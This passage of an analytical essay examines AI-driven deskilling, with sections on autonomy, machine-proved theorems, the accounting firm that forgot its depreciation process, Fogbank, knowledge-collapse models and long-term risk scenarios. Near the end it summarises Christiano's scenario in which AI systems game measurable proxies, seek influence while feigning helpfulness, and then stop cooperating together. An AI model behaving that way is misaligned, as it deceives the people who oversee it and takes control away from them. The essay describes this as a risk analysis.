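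Appiah offers no measurements to support these predictions. He also has to show that the loss would change who people are for the worse, because writing changed who people are too, and he thinks that was a gain on balance.

Empathy is the easiest case. Ruth's adviser can tell her when her father is lonely, and she can visit him every time. But he may want her to notice this herself, and he might be hurt to learn that she came because of a reminder. The reminders don't make her visits less frequent or pleasant, but the visits no longer show that she pays attention to him.

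Ruth loses something by relying on the adviser, whether or not a close relationship counts as a result. Someone might object that it does count, so her father still values her empathy only for what it produces. If "results" includes everything that anyone values, the fourth condition is always true, but the perfect adviser is impossible because it can't give Ruth the result of having noticed something herself.

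### Two proposals for what to protect

Ferdman's *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*, 2025) distinguishes ordinary skills from core human capacities, a distinction that may help identify which thinking, if any, has value of its own. Losing a skill such as basket-weaving or coding may be harmless, but Ferdman thinks we should always worry about losing the capacities to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to exert one's will. The will matters especially because developing any of the others takes effort.

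The argument is a form of perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising human capacities. Ferdman borrows an example in which someone who climbs Mount Everest achieves something valuable, while someone who reaches the summit by helicopter only gets the view. If Ruth's decisions are similar, relying on the adviser gives her the result without the achievement.

Ferdman is mainly concerned with people's surroundings, not their individual choices. A library gives people the chance to read, which exercises their capacity to know, while a "capacity-hostile environment" offers few activities that exercise the core capacities. People usually learn to value a capacity by practising it alongside others who already value it, so someone who has developed it only a little may not see why to develop it further. Ferdman therefore thinks it unrealistic to expect individuals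 to resist such an environment by willpower. If all of Ruth's friends follow advisers too, she may have nobody to talk a decision over with.

One objection is that people differ about the good life. A nun who has vowed obedience may live well while making few decisions, and so may a carpenter who is happy to leave money and politics to his wife. A government that followed Ferdman's list might impose the ideals of people who enjoy thinking. Ferdman can reply that a good environment only offers opportunities, as a library does without forcing anyone to read. That reply supports funding libraries, but it would not justify banning a popular AI assistant for making life too easy.

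*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from autonomy instead. It finds nothing wrong with using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but something wrong with relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay. It identifies three groups of fundamental skills that people should not lose to AI:

- general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime;
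- skills for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions;
- skills that AI can't simulate, such as moral thinking and decisions based on values.

The third group is the weakest. AI can't fully take over a skill it can't simulate. If AI later learns to simulate the skill, it drops off the list, although people may have as much reason as before to maintain that skill.

The paper offers four arguments for protecting these skills. They differ in how well they work against a perfect adviser:

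| Argument | Force against a perfect adviser |
|---|---|
| People would become unhealthily dependent | Only if dependence is bad even when nothing goes wrong |
| An electromagnetic pulse could knock out electronics | None, because the adviser is always available |
| Autonomy is valuable to human beings | Full |
| People have a right to an open future | Strongest for children, who haven't yet chosen how to live |

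The risk of an electromagnetic pulse is a good reason to keep reserve skills, but it concerns the first condition, not the fourth. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg popularized the right to an open future, arguing that adults shouldn't close off a child's options before the child is old enough to choose among them. An adult who is tired of making decisions after forty years can choose to follow an adviser, but a child who has followed one since the age of five has never learned to decide without one.

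This makes the fundamental skills approach easier to defend to people who disagree about the good life. A future nun and a future politician both need to be able to make an informed decision about what to become. Autonomy is not a neutral value either, since some communities rank obedience above it. But teaching children to make decisions is a smaller demand on those communities than expecting their adult members to keep exercising every capacity on Ferdman's list.

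### What chess can and can't show

People kept playing chess after the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, years after programs had become far better than any human. If people value thinking for its own sake, perhaps they will also keep doing it, and nobody needs to protect it.

Even on this objection, people value some skills for more than their results, since nobody needs the result of an amateur chess game. Matuschak gives other examples, such as dancing, playing the cello and solving crosswords, where the pleasure comes from doing the activity oneself. Chess is therefore evidence against the fourth condition, at least for games, but it is reassuring only about whether people will keep practising.

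Even there, chess is a favourable case. Its rules ban help from computers during a game, and websites match players with opponents of similar strength. Ruth's decision about her father has no such rules, and she has a good reason to use the adviser because the result matters to him.

Music is a less comforting precedent. Appiah writes that in middle-class homes in nineteenth-century Europe, people who loved music usually played it. Families got to know symphonies by playing four-hand piano arrangements. After the gramophone arrived, many of those pianos fell out of use. People could hear far more music, performed far better, but fewer knew a piece the way a player does.

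Many of those families had presumably practised because they wanted to hear music, and they stopped when they could hear it without practising. People who wanted to play carried on. Most people probably think about their own lives partly to get answers and partly for the sake of thinking, so with a perfect adviser many of them might do less of it, even if they valued the thinking more than they realised.

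### Mathematics when machines prove the theorems

Mathematicians now have a nearly perfect adviser for one type of question. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls huge. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even approximate solutions much better than those from current methods are extremely hard to find. In November, Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic then proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s, and that OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

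Some of the October proofs came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. But the day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. It used a new construction that she called "alien craziness", and it relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out its approach.

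A correct proof that nobody understands is still useful. It settles that the theorem is true, so mathematicians can build on it and stop looking for counterexamples. For example, the Max Cut problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If such a proof established the Unique Games Conjecture, which is still open, researchers would know without reading it that no efficient method can guarantee a better approximation for Max Cut than the best existing one, unless P equals NP.

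They do have to understand what the theorem says. Someone may translate a theorem into Lean's language wrongly, and then Lean verifies a different theorem from the one intended (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). So somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original conjecture, which is usually much less work than following the proof.

Such a proof doesn't show why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a handwritten proof as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," he writes. In Hills's terms, he could follow the argument but couldn't explain it in his own words or say what would happen if the problem changed slightly. Lean's certificate likewise leaves mathematicians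 without the intuition. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof may exist, using a different construction, and knowing that the present one is correct doesn't settle whether she is right.

Whether that is a serious loss depends on what mathematics is for. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real aim is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes a blunter version of his view: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston's example was the controversy after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. He thought people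 objected because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

Not everyone agrees. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes some mathematicians who treat the field as a competitive sport and others who care most about joy, education or applications. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm may care only that it works. Mathematics then meets the fourth condition for the engineer but not for Thurston, even if both use the same theorem.

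Even before AI, mathematicians often relied on proofs they didn't understand, as Hardwig would expect. Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several famous results and trusted the authors and, he hoped, other readers. Those authors understood their proofs, but when an AI system produces a proof on its own, there may at first be nobody who can explain it.

That may change quickly, partly with AI's help. Moshkovitz got clearer statements of two of the paper's central claims by asking a chatbot to combine remarks scattered throughout it. Fortnow asked another chatbot to write a more readable version of the whole proof. Mathematicians have also long improved on one another's proofs. Fortnow says he only really understood the 1985 result years later, when he helped write a new proof of it. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, mentions a recent post by the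 mathematician Terence Tao that offers a "digestion" of a proof of Sendov's conjecture, a statement about polynomials. If people rework the AI proofs in this way, they may understand more mathematics than they would have without those proofs.

But they need a reason to do it. By Thurston's account, he proved a series of theorems in the 1970s about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, and expected other people to join in. Instead, many left the field, and mathematicians advised students to stay out of it because he was "cleaning it out". He concluded that he had given people theorems when they also needed his ways of thinking. On a smaller scale, Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, and never wrote up the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would, but later realised that he had removed the incentive by claiming the result.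 An AI company that releases hundreds of proofs in a day could have the same effect on whole fields.

Braverman argues that mathematicians will have to decide for themselves what to reward. Proving a hard theorem was usually enough to show that someone was doing valuable work, but it no longer is now that machines can produce proofs easily. AI can help people explore questions, he says, but it can't decide what matters to them. This resembles the problem with Ruth's adviser. Even if an AI system could predict which theorems mathematicians would come to value, the answer might depend on which ones they had worked on. Braverman also thinks that mathematicians can decide credibly what to reward only if plenty of them are still doing mathematics.

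STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, is already trying to reward understanding directly. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. The conference received 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. It now requires authors to submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining their work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one listed author must appear on screen and cover the main ideas, the intuition behind the proofs and the hardest steps. AI may help prepare the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

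The rule treats understanding as part of what a researcher contributes, not just a way to reach the theorem. It is an imperfect test, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, much as Fortnow could have recited the steps of the proof, and a recording can't answer questions. Hiring committees can question candidates directly. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theorists who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to examine more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. They suggest a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. The committee could then change one assumption in the theorem and ask what happens to the proof.

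## Losses that go unnoticed or cannot be undone

The fifth condition of the argument from need is that people would notice a mistake about the other four and could undo it in time. Few employers test understanding as directly as a hiring committee can with a chalk talk, and good results make a loss of skill harder to notice. Undoing the loss depends on which people and resources are left to learn from.

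### Why good results hide a loss of skill

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that experts who use AI may miss their own decline, because they have given up some of the thinking but not the task. A surgeon with an AI assistant still operates regularly, so she may not feel out of practice the way someone who gave up the piano would. She may take a run of successful operations as evidence that her skills are sharp, without asking whether she could still find her way around the anatomy alone. Trainees may also overestimate their skills because the help makes the work feel easy. The paper presents this as a theory and reports no new data.

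An improving machine can hide a large loss of human skill. Suppose a program finds 90 percent of tumours and a radiologist finds 80 percent of those it misses, so together they find 98 percent. Five years later the program finds 95 percent but she finds only half of the rest, so together they find 97.5 percent. The hospital would need records of about 14,000 tumours from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that half-point drop. If it tested her without the program, and her detection rate had fallen from 80 to 50 percent, it would need only about 40 tumours from each period.

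### Whether people notice

People do misjudge work they have done with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with AI help. They scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Because they were judging what they had achieved with the AI, this error doesn't show that they misjudged what they could do alone.

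People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In experiments from *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted they would. Someone who underestimates their use of AI probably gets less practice than they think.

The best evidence on how well people judge their unaided ability is more reassuring. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults practise fractions with or without an AI assistant, then tested everyone without AI. People in every group underestimated their scores, and those who had used AI were not significantly worse at judging themselves. This conflicts with the Turkish experiment, where students with the chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. Perhaps the adults expected to do badly because they remembered finding fractions hard, whereas the students were confident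 because they had just got through a worksheet.

Maier and colleagues also showed some participants how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their learning. This roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half, which would turn an even chance into about 60 percent. Awarding points for using less help had no effect on either. So at least some people will rely less on a machine once they see what they lose by relying on it, although this experiment covered a single session of school arithmetic.

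*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge themselves when they routinely hand work to AI. But a review of negative effects will tend to miss results like Maier's.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff on a German campus three times over about six months, during which the share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent. The table shows how many were confident that they could solve problems on their own or check an answer.

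| Confident that they could | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve difficult problems | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Solve complex problems | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Check answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |

If these people were losing skill, some of them seem to have noticed, but the survey can't show that they were losing any. The three waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and they were not all the same people. The fall from 90 to 73 percent is the difference between 18 out of 20 people and 16 out of 22. The share of students also rose from 43 to 61 percent, which might by itself have lowered average confidence. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group and ran no significance tests.

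Participants also solved four mathematics problems and could use ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure unaided skill either. Overall accuracy hardly changed across the three waves (75, 76 and 72 percent). On the hardest problem, about half the answers were right in every wave, but the share of people who thought their answer was correct rose from 64 to 94 percent. (One of the paper's tables gives 13 percent accuracy on that problem in the last wave, but another gives 11 correct answers out of 23, which is 48 percent.) People may lose confidence in their own ability and still trust the answers they give.

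None of these studies followed experienced professionals for years and compared what they thought they could do alone with what they could actually do. The closest is a case in which a company took the machine away.

### The accountants who had to relearn their work

Crowston and Bolici's example of a company that forgot one of its own accounting processes comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). The firm is in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. The team interviewed 13 of them, some more than once, as well as two people at the software's maker and an expert from the national accountants' association. The researchers discovered the loss by accident while studying automation in general.

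The forgotten process concerned fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which a company keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its life, which they call depreciation. In the firm's country, the accounts and the tax return follow different depreciation rules, so somebody has to track the difference from year to year. Otherwise, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

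Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought software that calculated the depreciation, filled in the tax forms and updated itself when the law changed. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at these explanations. "You didn't have to think about anything at all," said one with 15 years at the firm. The accountants began sending the software's reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office had questions, one accountant pasted in the reply the software suggested.

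As a precaution, managers had made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others. But they only encouraged the rest to go to training, and never tested what they knew. One accountant recalled often tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already handled what the trainer was explaining. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that two processes reinforced each other. Accountants paid less attention because they saw no errors, so they forgot more and depended more on the software. Managers saw good results and felt no need to enforce the training that would have slowed this.

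The accountants said the software worked impeccably. The first condition, that the machine stays available, failed in 2015, when managers withdrew the software because they wanted every department on one system. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on it. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for training was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

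Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had entered the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't known that the old software had been entering them. Clients asked how they could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the software's maker to trace the missing entries and produce correct reports.

To recover the skill, the accountants studied old client files and tried to work out from exported spreadsheets how the software had calculated its figures. They read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on an outside course, this time making attendance compulsory, and had them write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

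Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on people's memories and did not test anyone's skill. Two of the accountants they quote joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points, so part of the firm's problem was never-skilling. Still, the case shows that a whole team and its managers can miss a loss for seven years. They could repair it because the tax rules were public, a director still knew the work well, outside consultants could fix the urgent errors, and the mistakes led to lost money and trust rather than deaths.

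### Why records may not bring a craft back

The hardest losses to undo, short of a permanent loss of human influence, are those where nobody is left to teach the skill. People can sometimes rebuild a craft from written records, but records contain only what somebody knew and thought worth writing down.

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. A government plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. The government needed more when it decided to refurbish one of these warheads, the W76. In a 2009 report, the US Government Accountability Office found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Solving the production problems cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

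Better records might not have been enough. According to an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal the same year, engineers followed the old process in a new plant, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the original raw material had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers couldn't have recorded this because they didn't know the impurity mattered.

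The knowledge of how to make Fogbank disappeared with the workforce after the government stopped production, not because machines took over the work. But automation can have the same effect if it leaves a craft without practitioners. Even a craft that is still in use can be hard to learn from documents. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no team had succeeded by using written sources alone. The teams needed contact with people who had already built one.

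The loss of the ability to make Fogbank was also easy to notice, because the government could test a sample and see that it was wrong. If a society lost some of its ability to judge evidence, the people checking for the loss would have to use the ability that had declined.

### What may have happened in Tasmania

The best-known theory of how a whole society loses skills concerns Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Their ancestors had stopped making bone tools roughly 3,500 years ago, and they no longer ate fish with scales, which their ancestors had caught.

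In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, every member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last one. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average skill changes in each generation by:

*−α + β(0.577 + ln N)*

Here *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the best practitioner, and it is larger for harder skills. *β* is how widely learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. With more learners, the best one, whom the next generation copies, is likely to be better.

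A skill declines if the number of learners, *N*, is too small for the difficulty of the task. If *α* is eight times *β*, a society needs about 1,700 learners to maintain the skill, and if it is nine times *β*, about 4,600. A population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and slowly lose the second, even if everyone tried as hard as they could to learn both.

Critics doubt both the model and its application to Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment and way of life. People who stop making a tool because they no longer need it haven't suffered a harmful loss. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people in small societies learn many skills from their parents, not from the best practitioner in the whole population. If so, a larger population helps much less. They also argued that the archaeological evidence doesn't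 support a general link between population size and the complexity of tools. The bone tools disappeared thousands of years after the island was cut off, so there was plenty of time for other causes to play a part.

In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of different sizes passed on designs in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the design of a complicated fishing net. This gives some support to the idea that small groups lose complex skills more easily, though it doesn't settle whether that happened in Tasmania.

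The population in Henrich's model is the number of people learning the skill, not the number alive. So if machines do a job so well that only a few hundred people worldwide still learn to do it by hand, the craft has a small population. Videos and manuals should help by making learners' copies more accurate, which lowers *α*, but they can't supply the rare learner who improves on the teacher.

### How sensible choices remove a shared reserve

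People can lose a skill that they all want someone to keep. Suppose 1,000 engineers run power grids with the help of software, and each would need 20 hours of practice a year to stay able to restart a grid by hand. In a crisis, 50 of them would have to do it.

Suppose 1,000 engineers each spend 20 hours a year practising how to restart power grids. If 950 stop practising, they save 19,000 hours a year and do no harm. If the last 50 also stop, the group saves only another 1,000 hours a year, but nobody can restart the grids. If a crisis without enough skilled engineers would do damage worth a million hours of work, and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 10,000 hours a year, ten times the 1,000 hours needed to keep 50 engineers in practice.

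The reserve can still disappear without anyone being lazy or mistaken, because each engineer has a good reason to stop practising. If the resulting loss falls equally on all 1,000, each can expect to lose 10 hours a year. Even an engineer who knew that she was the fiftieth, and that the reserve depended on her, would save 20 hours by stopping and lose only 10. Most would not know how many others were still practising and could reasonably assume that enough were.

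The engineers can prevent this loss cheaply if they share the cost. If each contributes the value of one hour a year, they can pay 50 people for 20 hours of practice each, and every contributor avoids an expected loss of 10 hours. They should pay for about 70 people, because some will be ill or far away when needed. If each has an 80 percent chance of being available, paying for 70 gives a better than 95 percent chance of having at least 50. But someone has to organise the payments and check that the 70 can still do the work.

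### A model of AI and knowledge collapse

General knowledge may depend on similar unpaid contributions. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a society in which people add to this knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault mainly wants her own system to work. If she also posts an explanation online, many others benefit, but she gains little.

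The model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of a particular person's situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary, uses the example of investing. An investor needs to know how shares and bonds work, but also how much risk she can personally tolerate. The main version of the model makes four assumptions:

1. A good decision requires both kinds of knowledge, and knowing the particular situation is worthless without general knowledge.
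2. The same effort produces both, but people are rewarded only for what they learn about their own situation.
3. AI gives advice about particular situations and adds nothing to general knowledge.
4. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Better AI advice helps people immediately. It also gives them less reason to learn for themselves, so they contribute less to general knowledge. With less general knowledge, learning about one's own situation is worth less too, and people make even less effort. If *X* measures how accurate a generation's general knowledge is, and *c* is everything that generation contributes, the next generation inherits *X′*, where:

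*1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + Σ²*

Suppose the rate at which the world changes, *Σ²*, is 0.1 and the level of knowledge, *X*, is 5. People then have to contribute 5 units each generation to keep knowledge at that level. If they contribute only 2, knowledge declines but settles at about 3.6. It vanishes only if contributions keep shrinking as knowledge does.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a society can become trapped with no general knowledge only if people's effort to learn responds very strongly to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. At exactly 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34 percent. Above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once AI is accurate enough, every society does, however much it starts with. Below 4, there is no such trap, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under mild further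 assumptions, people are best off with AI of limited accuracy.

An elasticity of 4 is a high threshold. Economists usually estimate that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. Learning may respond more strongly, because people can stop studying a subject without losing their jobs, but nobody has measured that response for this purpose. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) lists this missing measurement among its five criticisms of the model.

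Several changes would weaken or reverse the result. Professional standards can require a minimum of learning, which makes effort less elastic. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of doctors' mandatory years of training. Better sharing of what people discover always helps in the model, because it makes each contribution useful to more people and gives others more reason to learn. If AI improved that sharing quickly enough as it became more accurate, the gain could outweigh the loss of effort. General knowledge would also depend less on people's own learning if society could pay for it separately, as it does with basic research.

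The third assumption, that AI produces no general knowledge itself, is the most doubtful. If AI produces any, the model no longer predicts that general knowledge falls to zero, though it may still fall a long way. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. The theorems that AI systems proved in October and November 2026 are examples. The assumption is more plausible for medicine or management, where checking an idea may take years and depend on people trying it out.

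Hollis Robbins raises a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the model lives for one period, so the young never live alongside older people, and Robbins argues that including older people would change the results about stability. In real societies, older people often teach for reasons other than pay. This could slow the decline considerably, but only as long as the older generation learned something worth teaching.

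Evidence from outside the model is limited. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This fits the mechanism, since people who get an answer from a chatbot don't leave it online for others. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, because many questions on such sites have been answered before, and losing those would do little harm.

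Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate as a remedy. A regulator would first suppress its accuracy until general knowledge recovered, then allow accuracy up to a fixed limit. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible. It would be hard to defend to a patient who received worse advice today so that doctors would know more in twenty years. Improving how people share knowledge would not require giving anyone worse advice.

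Knowledge can collapse in the model even though the people in it understand their situation perfectly. As with the engineers' reserve, nobody has enough reason to act alone to prevent the loss. The fifth condition could therefore fail even if everyone noticed the loss.

### Signs that people can observe

Ordinary results can look good while skill declines, so organisations have to look for other signs. Each sign in the table can also have a harmless explanation.

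| Sign | How to look for it | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided scores fall | Give the same people comparable tasks every year with the machine off | The tasks were harder, or people didn't try |
| Confidence doesn't fall with the scores | Ask people to predict their score before each test | They were always overconfident |
| Nobody is left who can teach the skill | Count the people who have recently done the task unaided and could train others | Nobody needs the skill, as with Morse code |
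| There is no test with the machine off | Ask when the last one took place | The skill has no remaining use |

Losing a skill is more dangerous when the person doesn't notice the loss. A pilot who knows his navigation is rusty can ask for practice or call for help early, but one who doesn't may find out in bad weather. Comparing the predictions of people who use a machine with those of people who don't would show whether it has made the users' judgement worse.

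For the third sign, the time teachers have left matters more than how many there are. If training a successor takes eight years and the last good teacher retires in six, the organisation is already too late to pass on the whole skill, even though somebody can still do the work. A written manual may narrow the gap, but the only reliable way to test whether it does is to have a newcomer try to learn from it while the teacher is still there to correct mistakes.

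The first two signs show up only in tests. Where tests are impractical, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching how people work. Managers can check whether staff know what the software is doing, keep up with changes in their field and examine its results before passing them on. These habits are only indirect evidence of skill, but they are easier to observe than skill itself.

A manager at the accounting firm could have spotted the problem in 2014, a year before the firm stopped using the software. The accountants weren't worried, nobody had tested them, and the firm relied on one person to keep the others up to date. If the manager had asked them to prepare one client's tax report in a spreadsheet, they would probably have left out the depreciation differences. They could then have found the omission by comparing their report with the software's.

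## A world without human reasoning as a risk scenario

The accounting firm recovered its forgotten process partly because outside consultants still understood it. A society in which nobody reasoned well any more would have no outsiders to call on. Writers on AI have warned of at least three different futures like this.

Suppose an AI system advises a coastal town against raising its sea wall, but the advice ignores storm surges. The councillors might miss the omission because they can no longer reason well unaided (lost ability). They might be able to spot it but approve the advice without reading it (unused judgement). Or they might spot it and vote for a higher wall that nobody builds, because AI systems acting for the treasury and the insurers have already committed the money elsewhere (lost influence).

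| Version | Would a test of unaided reasoning reveal it? | What might put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Yes | Education and practice |
| Unused judgement | No | Time to think, and a duty to give reasons |
| Lost influence | No | Power to enforce decisions that AI systems or their owners resist |

Only lost ability involves skill atrophy or never-skilling, but each version can lead to the others. For example, councillors may stop reading the advice if their votes change nothing, and if they never read it, they may eventually be unable to follow it.

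A risk scenario is a course of events that people plan against whether or not they expect it. A hospital that holds a fire drill isn't predicting a fire. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that preparing for unlikely but severe outcomes from AI is prudent rather than pessimistic. They adapt a formula from safety engineering:

*Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope*

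The formula is a way to organise the problem, not to calculate an answer. People who can work out what has gone wrong are part of a society's ability to cope, so losing them makes many other hazards worse.

### Forster's Machine

E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines people living in separate underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. They distrust first-hand ideas, and a popular lecturer advises his audience to learn about the French Revolution through a long chain of commentators, each reporting what the last one thought. The engineers who understood the whole Machine are dead. They left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them.

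Then small things go wrong. The music develops gasping sighs, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water starts to stink. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, get used to each fault and stop complaining. When the beds fail to appear, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Finally the Machine stops, and its inhabitants die in the dark.

Forster's story is mainly about lost ability, since nobody could repair the Machine even if they tried. But unlike the accountants, who saw no errors for seven years, his characters notice many faults and lower their standards to match. The disaster also doesn't require the Machine to be hostile.

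A story isn't evidence that any of this is likely. This one does include a reserve of people living on the surface. A rebel named Kuno has seen them, and he dies believing that they will carry on.

### Christiano's account of how reasoning loses its grip

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how human reasoning could stop steering events without getting any worse. *What failure looks like* starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to count reported crimes than to know how much crime there is. AI systems that learn by trial and error become very good at improving whatever someone measures. Christiano's account then goes roughly like this:

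1. Companies and governments use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.
2. The stand-ins come apart from the real goals. Law enforcement, for example, reduces complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures.
3. For a while, people recognise these problems and improve the measures.
4. The system grows too complex for people to correct, so they use trial and error for the correcting too, and that process also pursues something measurable.
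5. Large attempts at reform fail because millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, work against them.

Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People really would get richer for a while, so informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a time when most of them thought something was.

The people in Christiano's scenario lose influence because they become weaker, but only in comparison with the machines. Similarly, the best human chess players are still very good, but they can't affect the outcome of a match between two programs. Christiano presents this scenario as what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend, so it isn't a forecast for every future with powerful AI.

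Unaided ability matters more in the second half of Christiano's account, in which some AI systems seek influence and behave helpfully because that is the best way to get it. During a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, many of these systems fail or stop cooperating at the same time. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand this unless they had already made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines.

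### Enfeeblement

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed "human enfeeblement" as a type of risk, meaning that people might become physically or mentally weaker as AI systems assist them or interfere with them. Their proposed safeguard suits this loss of ability, because societies would agree on measures of literacy, numeracy, attention span, working memory and interpersonal skills, and monitor them for decline.

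Hendrycks and Mazeika use "enfeeblement" to describe a humanity that can no longer govern itself and depends completely on machines, as in the film *WALL-E*. In their scenario, AI does a growing share of work faster and more cheaply, and organisations hand over control to keep up. People lose their economic role, struggle to get back into automated industries, and have few reasons to acquire knowledge or skills. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and colleagues add a feedback loop in which AI makes society's problems faster and more complicated, and relying on AI even more may become the only workable response.

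Bainbridge's plant operators became unable to take control because they had lost their skills. Hendrycks and his colleagues describe people who lose their role first, and whose skills then fade because those skills are no longer needed. Regular drills might have helped Bainbridge's operators, but they would do much less for people who have no job in which to use what they practise.

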